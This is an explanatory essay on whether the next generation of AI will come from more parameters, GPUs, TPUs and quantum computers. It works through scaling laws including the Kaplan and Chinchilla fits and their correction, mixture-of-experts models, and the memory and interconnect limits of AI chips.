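# Will more parameters, GPUs, TPUs and quantum computers produce the next generation of AI?

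## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets these numbers by trial and correction on a vast body of writing. The calculations run on special chips. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally made for drawing images, carry out thousands of calculations at once. Tensor processing units (TPUs) are Google's chips for the matrix multiplications that take up most of a neural network's training. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), the number of parameters in AI models has doubled about once a year since 2010, and the computation used to train them about every six months. Much of the recent improvement in the models' abilities came from this growth.

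One common forecast, which extends that history, is that the next generation of AI will come from more parameters, GPUs and TPUs, with quantum computers added. (A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which obey quantum mechanics, and for certain problems it needs far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer.) A rival view is that the quality of the training text, privacy protection, training methods and new kinds of chip matter at least as much.

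The forecast has no canonical statement. AI laboratories, chip makers and quantum companies each assert a part of it, and the whole can mean at least three things:

- Hardware and parameters suffice. Build bigger models on more chips and the next generation follows.
- All four ingredients are needed jointly. Without the quantum computers, say, the next generation does not arrive.
- Each ingredient merely contributes something.

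The sufficiency reading is doubtful if a large increase in scale brings little improvement, or if the gains depend on something that scale does not supply. A new generation built without a quantum computer would refute the joint reading. The contribution reading is nearly impossible to refute, so it is of very little use to a forecaster until someone estimates the size of each contribution.

### Who holds which view

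The closest current statement of the sufficiency reading comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that progress in machine intelligence is "driven by increasing computational power" and that he sees new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling". This is subtler than the claim that hardware suffices, because he thinks methods still matter. He regards deep learning as mostly an experimental science, in which better methods tend to be found where the computing power is.

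People who design chips make the claim more bluntly. Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of the Gemini models at Google, which designs TPUs, spent part of his keynote at the 2025 Hot Chips conference on what language models need. ServeTheHome, a site that covers server hardware, summarized his answer as more arithmetic and more parameters. Nvidia, which sells GPUs, makes a broader claim. Harris's *3 Ways NVIDIA Is Powering the Industrial Revolution* describes "three scaling laws", which cover the first stage of training, later training and computation while a model is answering. This view suits Nvidia's business, since GPUs are needed whichever of the three turns out to matter most, but it may also be right.

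Two IBM researchers, Gil and Green (2019), predicted in *The Future of Computing* that computing would rest on "bits + neurons + qubits", meaning conventional processors, neural networks and quantum processors combined in one system. They hoped that quantum processing would "unleash exponential advances in artificial intelligence". In support, they offered a tiny experiment in which a two-qubit processor sorted points into two classes with nearly perfect accuracy, using artificial data constructed to suit the method. Five years later Jamie Garcia, also of IBM, told VentureBeat that quantum computers might uncover patterns that shorten the training of language models. IBM builds quantum computers and sells access to them, and both statements are about what the machines might do.

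Nvidia's position on quantum computing has changed. In January 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted a wait of up to 30 years for "very useful" quantum computers, as the investors' site Insider Monkey recalled in *IonQ (IONQ) Just Landed Nvidia*. Less than two years later, Nvidia was working with the quantum company IonQ. In November 2026 it announced plans with IBM and the US physics laboratory Fermilab to connect quantum machines to supercomputers for scientific applications. Even so, Nvidia's own quantum staff have modest expectations. One of them, speaking on a panel that McKinsey wrote up, called quantum computing and AI "symbiotic" but expected quantum computing to be useful mainly for simulating nature, such as in work on drugs, materials and batteries. Quantum simulations might then supply training data to AI models in those fields, which is a narrow form of the contribution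 reading.

The rival view also has separate parts. John Hennessy, a computer architect at Stanford, stated the negative part on a slide about artificial general intelligence (AGI): "Simply scaling existing models is unlikely to achieve AGI" (Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*). Hennessy has chaired Alphabet, Google's parent company, so he is unlikely to be biased against scale. Kirk Bresniker, chief architect at Hewlett Packard Labs, warned in the same VentureBeat article of a "very, very hard ceiling". If the 2024 trend continued, he said, training one model would take more resources by the end of the decade than the whole industry could support. He proposed adding deductive reasoning to systems that learn by finding patterns in data. The research group Epoch AI provides some evidence for the emphasis on methods. It dates an acceleration in AI capabilities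 to a period of a few months in which developers relied more on reinforcement learning, let models reason at length and used more computation for each answer.

Gil and Green, who coined the slogan closest to the forecast, partly share this view. They did not think that simply adding hardware would be enough. Their essay gives as much room to new analogue chips as to neural networks on existing ones, and it lists privacy, security and the provenance of data among the difficulties ahead.

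### From a guessed word to a loss

Judging the claim requires a measure of how good a model is, and the most widely used one starts from the model's prediction of the next token in a text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; three English words make about four tokens. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

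Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of these errors over a long text. For a text of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is about 1.50. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 4.5, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four or five equally likely tokens.

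The logarithm is used because it converts a token's probability into the number of bits needed to encode it. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three, so a model that predicts text well can also compress it into less space. This is why Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as training a compressor.

Loss measures only the first stage, pretraining. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to reason. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training. It also does not reflect inference compute, the computation a finished model uses while answering.

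### What training costs

Call the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. The training compute C, counted in single arithmetic operations (FLOP), is then roughly

C ≈ 6ND.

The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. To make its prediction, the model multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. To learn from the error, it works backwards through the network. It uses one multiplication and one addition to pass the error back through the parameter to earlier layers, and another pair to work out how the parameter should change. These four operations bring the total to six. A model that is only answering skips the backward part and performs about 2N operations per token.

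The formula is an approximation, but it is good enough for most purposes. It leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N must count only the parameters in use. OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² ≈ 10²⁴ operations. By Our World in Data's figures, one high-end graphics card running at full speed performs about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so the training would take about 950 such cards running for a year.

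Parameters and chips play different roles in the formula. The number of chips, multiplied by their speed and running time, sets the compute budget C, which a developer can use for more parameters or more training tokens. With C fixed, doubling N halves the number of tokens the model can learn from. A forecast based on "more parameters and more GPUs" is therefore incomplete without the amount of training text, which has also grown. Our World in Data finds that training data has doubled every nine to ten months since 2010. Combined with a yearly doubling of parameters, this implies that compute should have grown a little under fivefold a year, not far from the fourfold growth that Our World in Data reports.

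### What would count as a next generation

A model belongs to the next generation if its loss is clearly lower than its predecessors' on the same unseen text, or if it can do things that the best public models of December 2026 cannot. Version numbers are a poor guide because companies choose them.

The loss test can now draw on figures OpenAI published in November 2026, which give the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the earlier period and 17% a year in the later one. A fall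 of about 0.15 on this text would take about a year at the new pace and seven years at the old, which seems a fair bar for "clear". OpenAI's series includes an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, its latest public model, so by this test the next generation may already be on the way.

This measure has flaws. OpenAI concedes that the sample is small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Models that split text into tokens differently are also hard to compare. A model can also fail the test because of a trivial defect. For example, a model that gave the letter Z zero probability could be highly capable and still have infinite loss on any text containing that letter, because −ln(0) is infinite.

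Abilities need to be measured as well as loss, because models with similar loss can differ in ability. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain due to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, looked for the same effect in 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. With loss held constant, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open models overall. It is unknown whether the same fraction holds for models inside the closed laboratories.

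Loss still matters for abilities, though. Du and colleagues (2024) found that on certain tasks, models of any size do no better than random guessing until their loss drops below a threshold. A modest fall in loss can therefore bring a new ability if it crosses such a threshold, but it may bring none if it doesn't.

The ability test is hard to apply in practice because the abilities in question "are getting harder to measure", as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A single benchmark will not settle the matter, because the acceleration Epoch AI reported did not show up on a coding test that allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools.

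### What "together" could mean

The forecast is that the ingredients will produce the next generation together, and "together" is a claim that can be checked. Suppose more compute alone lowers the loss by 0.05 and cleaner text alone lowers it by 0.03 (the numbers are invented). If both at once lower it by 0.08, the inputs do not interact, and "together" only means "as well as". If both lower it by 0.12, each makes the other more valuable. If both lower it by only 0.05, they are substitutes, and a developer who already has the extra compute gains nothing by adding cleaner text.

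Whether two improvements multiply or add can depend on what is measured, so a claim that they multiply should specify the measure. If a developer doubles its chips and adopts a training method that needs half the compute, the gains multiply, and it can do what used to take four times the hardware. But if each doubling reduces the loss by the same amount, the two reductions in loss add.

GPUs and TPUs are near substitutes, because an operation on one does the work of an operation on the other. Parameters and text are complements, because a huge model trained on little text learns little. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are harder to classify. Raschka treats pretraining as the source of the knowledge that later stages use, which makes the two complements. But Lorica relays Anthropic's worry that a cap on pretraining loss would lead laboratories to squeeze more out of reinforcement learning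 instead, which would make them substitutes. They can be complements over some ranges and substitutes over others.

The effect of quantum computers on AI would depend on what they can do. A machine that sped up a step of training would multiply the value of the other hardware. One that simulated molecules would add to the supply of data for chemistry but do little for a model that writes legal briefs. One that only broke codes would not affect AI training. Even the first case would not establish the joint reading, because nobody has such a speed-up, and the other hardware contributes just as much without it.

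## What adding parameters does to a model's error

Adding parameters to a language model lowers its loss, but each addition helps less than the one before. If the training text stays the same, the loss also approaches a limit that it can't fall below, however many parameters are added. Researchers know this from scaling laws, the formulas they fit to the results of many training runs. The best-known formula can be used to estimate how much further parameters alone could lower the loss, although some of its published constants were wrong.

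### How to fit a scaling law

The largest training runs are so expensive that a developer usually gets one attempt. To choose the model's size, researchers first train many small models with different numbers of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and record the final loss of each. They fit a formula to those losses and use it to forecast the loss of a much larger model.

The formulas that fit best are power laws, in which the loss depends on N or D raised to a fixed exponent. For models with plenty of text, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, arrived at

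L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. The formula is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, so extending the line gives a forecast. Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and saw no sign of the line bending at the upper end, but they expected it to flatten eventually because the loss cannot reach zero.

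"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also found that a model's shape has little effect on its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, after a small adjustment for the difference in parameter count. This made parameter count seem an adequate description of a model's size.

### Bigger models or more text?

Training compute C is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues favoured the bigger model. They estimated that the best model size N grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text D only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use about 1.9 times as much text.

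In about two years, the largest models tripled in size while the amount of text they learned from barely changed. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher (2021) had 280 billion parameters and also learned from 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and learned from slightly fewer tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were far too big for their budgets. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split in three ways:

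- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. The loss traced a valley, and the bottom of the valley marked the best size.
- They fitted a single formula for the loss to all the runs.

All three methods suggested that the number of parameters and the number of training tokens should grow at about the same rate as compute increases. With ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. The resulting rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter.

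To test this, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of reasoning and language tasks, it averaged 65.1%, compared with 54.4% for Gopher. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on three of the four common-sense tests for which both had scores, although that model had over seven times as many parameters and used about 50% more compute by the 6ND formula.

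This is strong evidence against the idea that parameters are what matters. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text, so the experiment is not perfectly clean. With four times as much training text, it was also more likely to have seen test passages in training, which is why Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on its lower loss than on its exam results. But nobody has seriously revived the older advice, and the newer advice held up when *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-tested it under various changes to the method.

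### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, which determines how far each correction moves the parameters. Developers start it high and lower it gradually over a planned number of tokens, and the loss drops as they lower it. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for all their models and estimated the loss of a short run from the loss partway through a long one. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is worse than it would be at the end of a run planned to be short.

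This mistake made the best model size seem to rise faster with compute than it does. With a small budget, a larger model can only be trained for a shorter run, so the mistake made larger models look worse than they were. With a large budget, the runs got closer to the end of the schedule and the mistake mattered little.

Another cause is that Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, out of N because the curves looked cleaner without it. With their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model with 6 layers of width 256 has about 4.7 million parameters outside the table and 12.9 million in it. In a model with 48 layers of width 1,600, the table adds only about 5%. Leaving it out therefore makes small models look much smaller than they are, which exaggerates how fast model size grows along the curve. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal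 Scaling* lists several later attempts to reconcile the studies, including work on this point. The learning rate may turn out to be the less important cause.

The size of the models mattered too. Many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. The relation between compute and the best model size bends slightly, so small models give a misleading slope. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, Kaplan's formula gives a best size of 4.7 billion parameters and Hoffmann's gives 2.9 billion. DeepMind trained a model close to each size on that budget, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

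### The three-term law

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to all their runs is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Even an ideal predictor has some loss because text is never fully predictable. Nobody can be sure, for example, which word follows "she opened the door and saw". A/N^α, the parameter term, is the gap in loss between the ideal predictor and the best possible model with N parameters. B/D^β, the data term, is the further gap between that model and the one that training produces after a single pass through D tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains that part of the loss is inherent in language, part comes from having too few parameters, and the rest comes from having too little text.

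Adding parameters shrinks only the parameter term of the error. If the amount of training data, D, stays fixed, the most that adding parameters can do is remove that term.

For Chinchilla, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, the constants printed in the paper (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) give:

- parameter term: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083
- data term: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163
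- predicted loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.937

Ten times as many parameters would divide the parameter term by 10^0.34, about 2.2, and so lower the loss by about 0.045. Infinitely many would lower it by 0.083. Ten times as much text would lower it by about 0.078, nearly as much as infinitely many parameters, so readers of the paper could reasonably conclude that adding text would help more than adding parameters.

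That conclusion depends on a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a figure in DeepMind's paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly, for two reasons. DeepMind had rounded the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, and the smaller numbers triggered its stopping rule. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this.

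The original paper gave a suspiciously narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that relates the best N to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table shows the results of applying each set of constants to Chinchilla.

| | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Corrected |
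|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Parameter term | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Fall from 10 times the parameters | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| Fall from 10 times the text | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The most that adding parameters can lower the loss barely changes, from 0.083 to 0.081, but text loses its advantage. Ten times as much text now lowers the loss by 0.043, about the same as ten times as many parameters. Most of this change comes from the program that stopped early, not from the rounding. I would not read anything into the remaining difference of 0.002 between text and parameters, since the colours in the figure give the loss only to within about 0.01 and the standard error on B is more than half of B.

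The corrected constants are also consistent with Chinchilla's design. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, which means that a 1% increase in N would reduce the loss as much as a 1% increase in D. At Chinchilla's size, the two quantities are nearly equal with the corrected constants, at 0.0283 and 0.0275. With the published constants they are 0.028 and 0.046, so by DeepMind's own formula Chinchilla was trained on too little text. That formula implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected one implies about 20, in line with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself.

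### What a larger budget buys

Ten times the parameters and ten times the text each require ten times the compute, so comparing them is fair in that respect. A developer could also split the extra compute between them. With the corrected constants, the loss falls from Chinchilla's level as follows.

| Compute | All of the increase in parameters | Increase split between parameters and text |
|---|---|---|
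| 10 times | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| 100 times | 0.065 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 times | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| No limit | 0.081 | 0.157 |

A single tenfold increase in parameters alone wastes little. By the third, the model has already had nine tenths of the improvement possible from adding parameters, and a developer who had split the increase would have gained 50% more. When the loss falls by 0.045, the typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises by about 4.6%. For comparison, the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code has recently fallen by about 0.156 a year, although losses on different texts are only loosely comparable.

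The split column assumes that the extra text exists. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens, and Lovelace and colleagues point out that the three-term law treats every token as new. Repeated and synthetic text need a different formula, which comes later. The 20-to-1 ratio is also best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a small model on far more text than this ratio suggests because a small model is cheaper to run.

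In the three-term law the gains from parameters and text simply add up. Tenfold more of both lowers the loss by 0.045 + 0.043 = 0.088, so in terms of loss neither makes the other more valuable. The older formula is different. Kaplan and colleagues combined N and D as

L = [(N_c/N)^0.8 + D_c/D]^0.095,

where N_c = 8.8 × 10¹³ and D_c = 5.4 × 10¹³. At Chinchilla's size, far outside the range of their experiments, this formula gives a fall of 0.21 for tenfold more parameters, 0.02 for tenfold more text and 0.29 for both. The whole is larger than the sum of the parts, so here parameters and text are true complements. The formula also makes it easy to see why a laboratory that trusted it would put its money into parameters.

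Kaplan gave parameters (N) and data (D) the wrong relative weights, but he may have been right that they interact. *Skaling* (2026) keeps separate exponents for N and D, as Hoffmann's law does, but combines the terms more as Kaplan's does. On one large collection of runs, this cut the error in forecasting larger models by about two thirds, though it made little difference to the most distant forecasts. I suspect Hoffmann's additive law is a good approximation for models with a balance of parameters and data close to Chinchilla's, but a poor one for a huge model trained on very little text.

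### Mixture-of-experts models

All of this assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many of the largest models of 2026 are instead mixture-of-experts models, in which part of each layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. The size of such a model can be given as its total number of parameters or as its number of active parameters, which is how many it uses for one token.

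Kimi K3, whose parameters the Chinese company Moonshot released for download in July 2026, is an extreme example. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes how the router works. A token reaches each of these layers as a list of 7,168 numbers. The router uses these numbers to compute a score for each of 896 experts, adds a correction specific to each expert, and selects the 16 with the highest totals. The layer then combines the outputs of the 16, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Two other experts process every token.

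Each token uses only 1.8% of the selectable experts but 3.7% of all parameters, because it also passes through the shared parts of the network. Only these active parameters count towards training compute, so training K3 takes about 6.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters would take 27 times as many.

The inactive parameters must still stay in memory, because the model may use any of them for the next token. Even at four bits each, all 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. Kimi (2026), the model's launch post, recommends running it on 64 or more linked accelerators. The total number of parameters therefore determines how much memory a model needs, while the number of active ones mostly determines how much arithmetic it does.

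When models have both a total and an active parameter count, which model is bigger may depend on the count used. Moonshot's previous model had a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). That makes it 14 times the size of Chinchilla by total parameters but less than half the size by active parameters. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or 15.5 per total parameter and 484 per active parameter, so whether it had enough text under the 20-to-1 rule also depends on the count used. A developer can also raise the total without changing the active number. The Korean model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor, which raised the total to 688 billion while the active number stayed at 33 billion.

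In 2022 the evidence was mixed on whether the extra total parameters help. Hoffmann and colleagues cited a study in which the benefit of experts shrank as models grew, but they noted that it had trained every model on the same amount of text and might have underestimated the benefit. More recent fits show a benefit. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) extends the three-term law with terms for sparsity, which rises as the model uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token. At every training budget in the study, sparser models reached a lower loss, and the best design had more parameters in total and fewer active ones.

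*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) is consistent with this. With a fixed budget, a sparser model can have more total parameters, which lower its loss by more than the sparsity raises it. Sparser models do slightly worse when the total is fixed, but they also do less arithmetic per token in that comparison. In the study's fit, doubling the total lowers the loss by about 3.5%, though the total alone was not enough to identify the best design.

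"More parameters" can mean more computation per token, more memory, or both, so a forecast based on the parameter count alone is ambiguous by a factor of 27 for a model like K3. It is also unclear how long the gains from sparsity will last. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law rather than the exponents. If only the constants change, adding experts lowers the whole error curve once, and developers then face the same diminishing returns as before.

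### Why the curves are power laws

Hoffmann's team had theoretical reasons for the form of their law but not for its fitted values. Results about simpler networks and training procedures suggested exponents of about 1/2, but the fitted exponents were well below that.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have a theory that predicts the exponent for data from measurements of the text itself. Their idea is that more text lets a model make use of words further back. It goes in three steps:

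1. Words that are far apart tell you less about each other than neighbouring words do. If n is the distance in tokens, the strength of the correlation falls roughly as n^−b.
2. A model can only learn a correlation that stands out from chance. In a sample of D tokens, chance fluctuations have a size of about 1/√D. The correlation at distance n is therefore visible as long as n^−b exceeds D^−1/2, which means up to a distance of about D^(1/(2b)).
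3. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to guess. The uncertainty that remains above the floor falls roughly as n^−g. Putting in the distance from the previous step gives a loss above the floor that shrinks as D^(−g/(2b)).

The exponent is g/(2b), and both g and b are properties of the text. If b were 1, a model would need four times as much text to use context twice as long. Cagnetta and colleagues measured g and b on a collection of simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, then trained small models of two standard designs on each. The measured slopes agreed well with the predicted ones, without any constants adjusted to fit.

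I find this the most convincing account so far, because it could easily have failed. But it assumes that the model quickly learns whatever is within reach, which the team expects to be false for shallow networks. Both text collections are also tiny compared with those used to train large language models. The account explains the data term but not the parameter term, which matters most for a forecast about parameters.

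Other theories start from the frequencies of words. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) begins with Zipf's law, by which a few words are very common and most are rare. From this it derives how fast the vocabulary of a growing text expands, then how much new information the text keeps adding, and finally a scaling law for limited data, parameters or compute. The intuition is that there are always rarer things left to learn. But Zipf's law can't be the whole explanation, because *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power laws even for models trained on random walks through networks of points, where the data contain no power law.

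If the exponent comes from the text, as Cagnetta and colleagues argue, adding chips will move a developer along the curve but won't make it steeper. Hoffmann and colleagues hoped that future training methods would raise the exponents. Better methods could still lower the whole curve without raising the exponents.

### How far the curves can be trusted

Hoffmann's largest experimental model had 16 billion parameters, and only Gopher and Chinchilla tested the forecast at a larger size. Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the exponents. For a dense model with a trillion parameters, DeepMind's first method gave an optimal training set of 21 trillion tokens, while its flawed formula gave 94 trillion. Because the curve bends, Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that even their advice might overstate the best model size.

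The constants also depend on the dataset and training method. Lovelace and colleagues note that the best ratio of text to parameters varies from study to study, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which the best ratio was lower for better text. The three-term law has no term for text quality. The ceiling of 0.08 is therefore an estimate for a dense model of Chinchilla's size, trained with 2022 methods. I trust the general shape, in which adding parameters eventually has little effect if nothing else grows, much more than the number.

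Inferring a model's abilities from its loss is even harder. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large and varied test collection, but its abilities improved very unevenly. It scored 14 percentage points higher than Gopher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but no higher on PIQA, which tests everyday physical sense. It did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

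One reason is that loss depends on the probability of the right answer, while a test score depends on whether that answer ranks first. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% and that of a wrong one from 30% to 40%, its loss falls, but it still gets the question wrong. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that this difference mattered in practice when they let models of various sizes consult documents. The documents raised the probability of the right answer most in small models, but on multiple-choice tests they raised accuracy most in large ones.

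Singh and colleagues also fitted the three-term law separately to nine question-answering benchmarks, using the probability of the right answer. The exponent for parameters was 0.16 on a test of common sense and 0.53 on a set of science questions, so the same increase in size improves results by very different amounts on different tasks. The forecasts were less accurate for model sizes left out of the fit, with the average error on the science questions rising from 13% to 24%. These models had at most 3 billion parameters.

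## How GPUs and TPUs supply more computing power, and what limits them

Every extra parameter or token requires more arithmetic, nearly all of it matrix multiplication. GPUs and TPUs both do this very fast, by different methods. The chips keep improving, but most of the growth in training compute since 2020 has come from buying more of them and running them for longer. That growth depends on money, electricity and a few scarce parts.

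### How the chips multiply matrices

A layer of a language model holds its parameters in a matrix, which is a table of numbers. Each token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, and the layer turns it into a new list. To compute each number in the new list, the chip multiplies every number in the old list by a separate parameter and adds up the products. Turning 7,168 numbers (the width of Kimi K3) into 7,168 others takes about 51 million multiplications and nearly as many additions per token. No number in the new list depends on any other number in that list, so a chip can work on all of them at once.

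A large GPU has more than a hundred cores, which work side by side:

1. Software cuts the output matrix into tiles and gives each core a tile.
2. The core copies the inputs and parameters for its tile, one block at a time, from the chip's main memory into a small, fast store next to it.
3. Its tensor units, circuits that do nothing but multiply small matrices, multiply the blocks and add the results to running totals.
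4. The core writes the finished tile back to memory and takes another.

A TPU has fewer, much larger units. Each is a grid of multipliers, which Google enlarged from 128 × 128 to 256 × 256 in its 2024 generation. Every cell holds one parameter. Suppose a tiny grid holds 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row, and the token is the list (5, 6). The 5 enters the top left cell, which computes 5 × 1 = 5, sends the product down and passes the input to the right. Next, the 6 enters the bottom left cell, which computes 6 × 3 = 18, adds the 5 from above and outputs 23. Meanwhile, the top right cell computes 5 × 2 = 10 and sends that down. Finally, the bottom right cell computes 6 × 4 = 24, adds the 10 and outputs 34. The new list is (23, 34), and the chip read each input from memory only once. In a 256 × 256 grid, the chip uses each input it reads in 256 multiplications.

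The grid is good at matrix multiplication and little else. The newest TPU for training has a separate unit for the remaining steps and another processor for irregular memory lookups (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

### Why memory and links matter more than arithmetic

Both designs try to use each number many times per read because reading is slow. Nvidia says its current GPU, Rubin, can perform 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but Rubin's memory supplies only 19.2 × 10¹² bytes a second. The chip can therefore do about 910 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. An 8-bit parameter fills one byte and takes part in two operations per token, so the chip reaches full speed only if it uses each parameter for about 455 tokens per read.

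In pretraining this is easy, since the chip processes many thousands of tokens together. A model answering one user produces one token at a time, which would leave the chip at about 0.2% of its peak speed. Providers avoid this by answering hundreds of users at once. But the model also stores data about the earlier tokens of each conversation, called the KV cache, and users can't share it.

This memory is called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and consists of stacks of chips placed right beside the processor. Nvidia wanted faster HBM than it got. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that the company was aiming for 22 terabytes a second with Rubin and that memory makers were struggling to deliver it.

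Links between chips are slower still. A Rubin GPU exchanges data with the other GPUs in its rack at 3 terabytes a second and with the rest of the data centre at 0.45 terabytes a second, so each step outwards is more than six times slower than the one before. Training uses these links constantly, because groups of chips working on different pieces of text have to average their corrections before the next step, and chips that share a large matrix exchange partial results in every layer. According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the company chose the bandwidth of its new network to suit the training of models with trillions of parameters.

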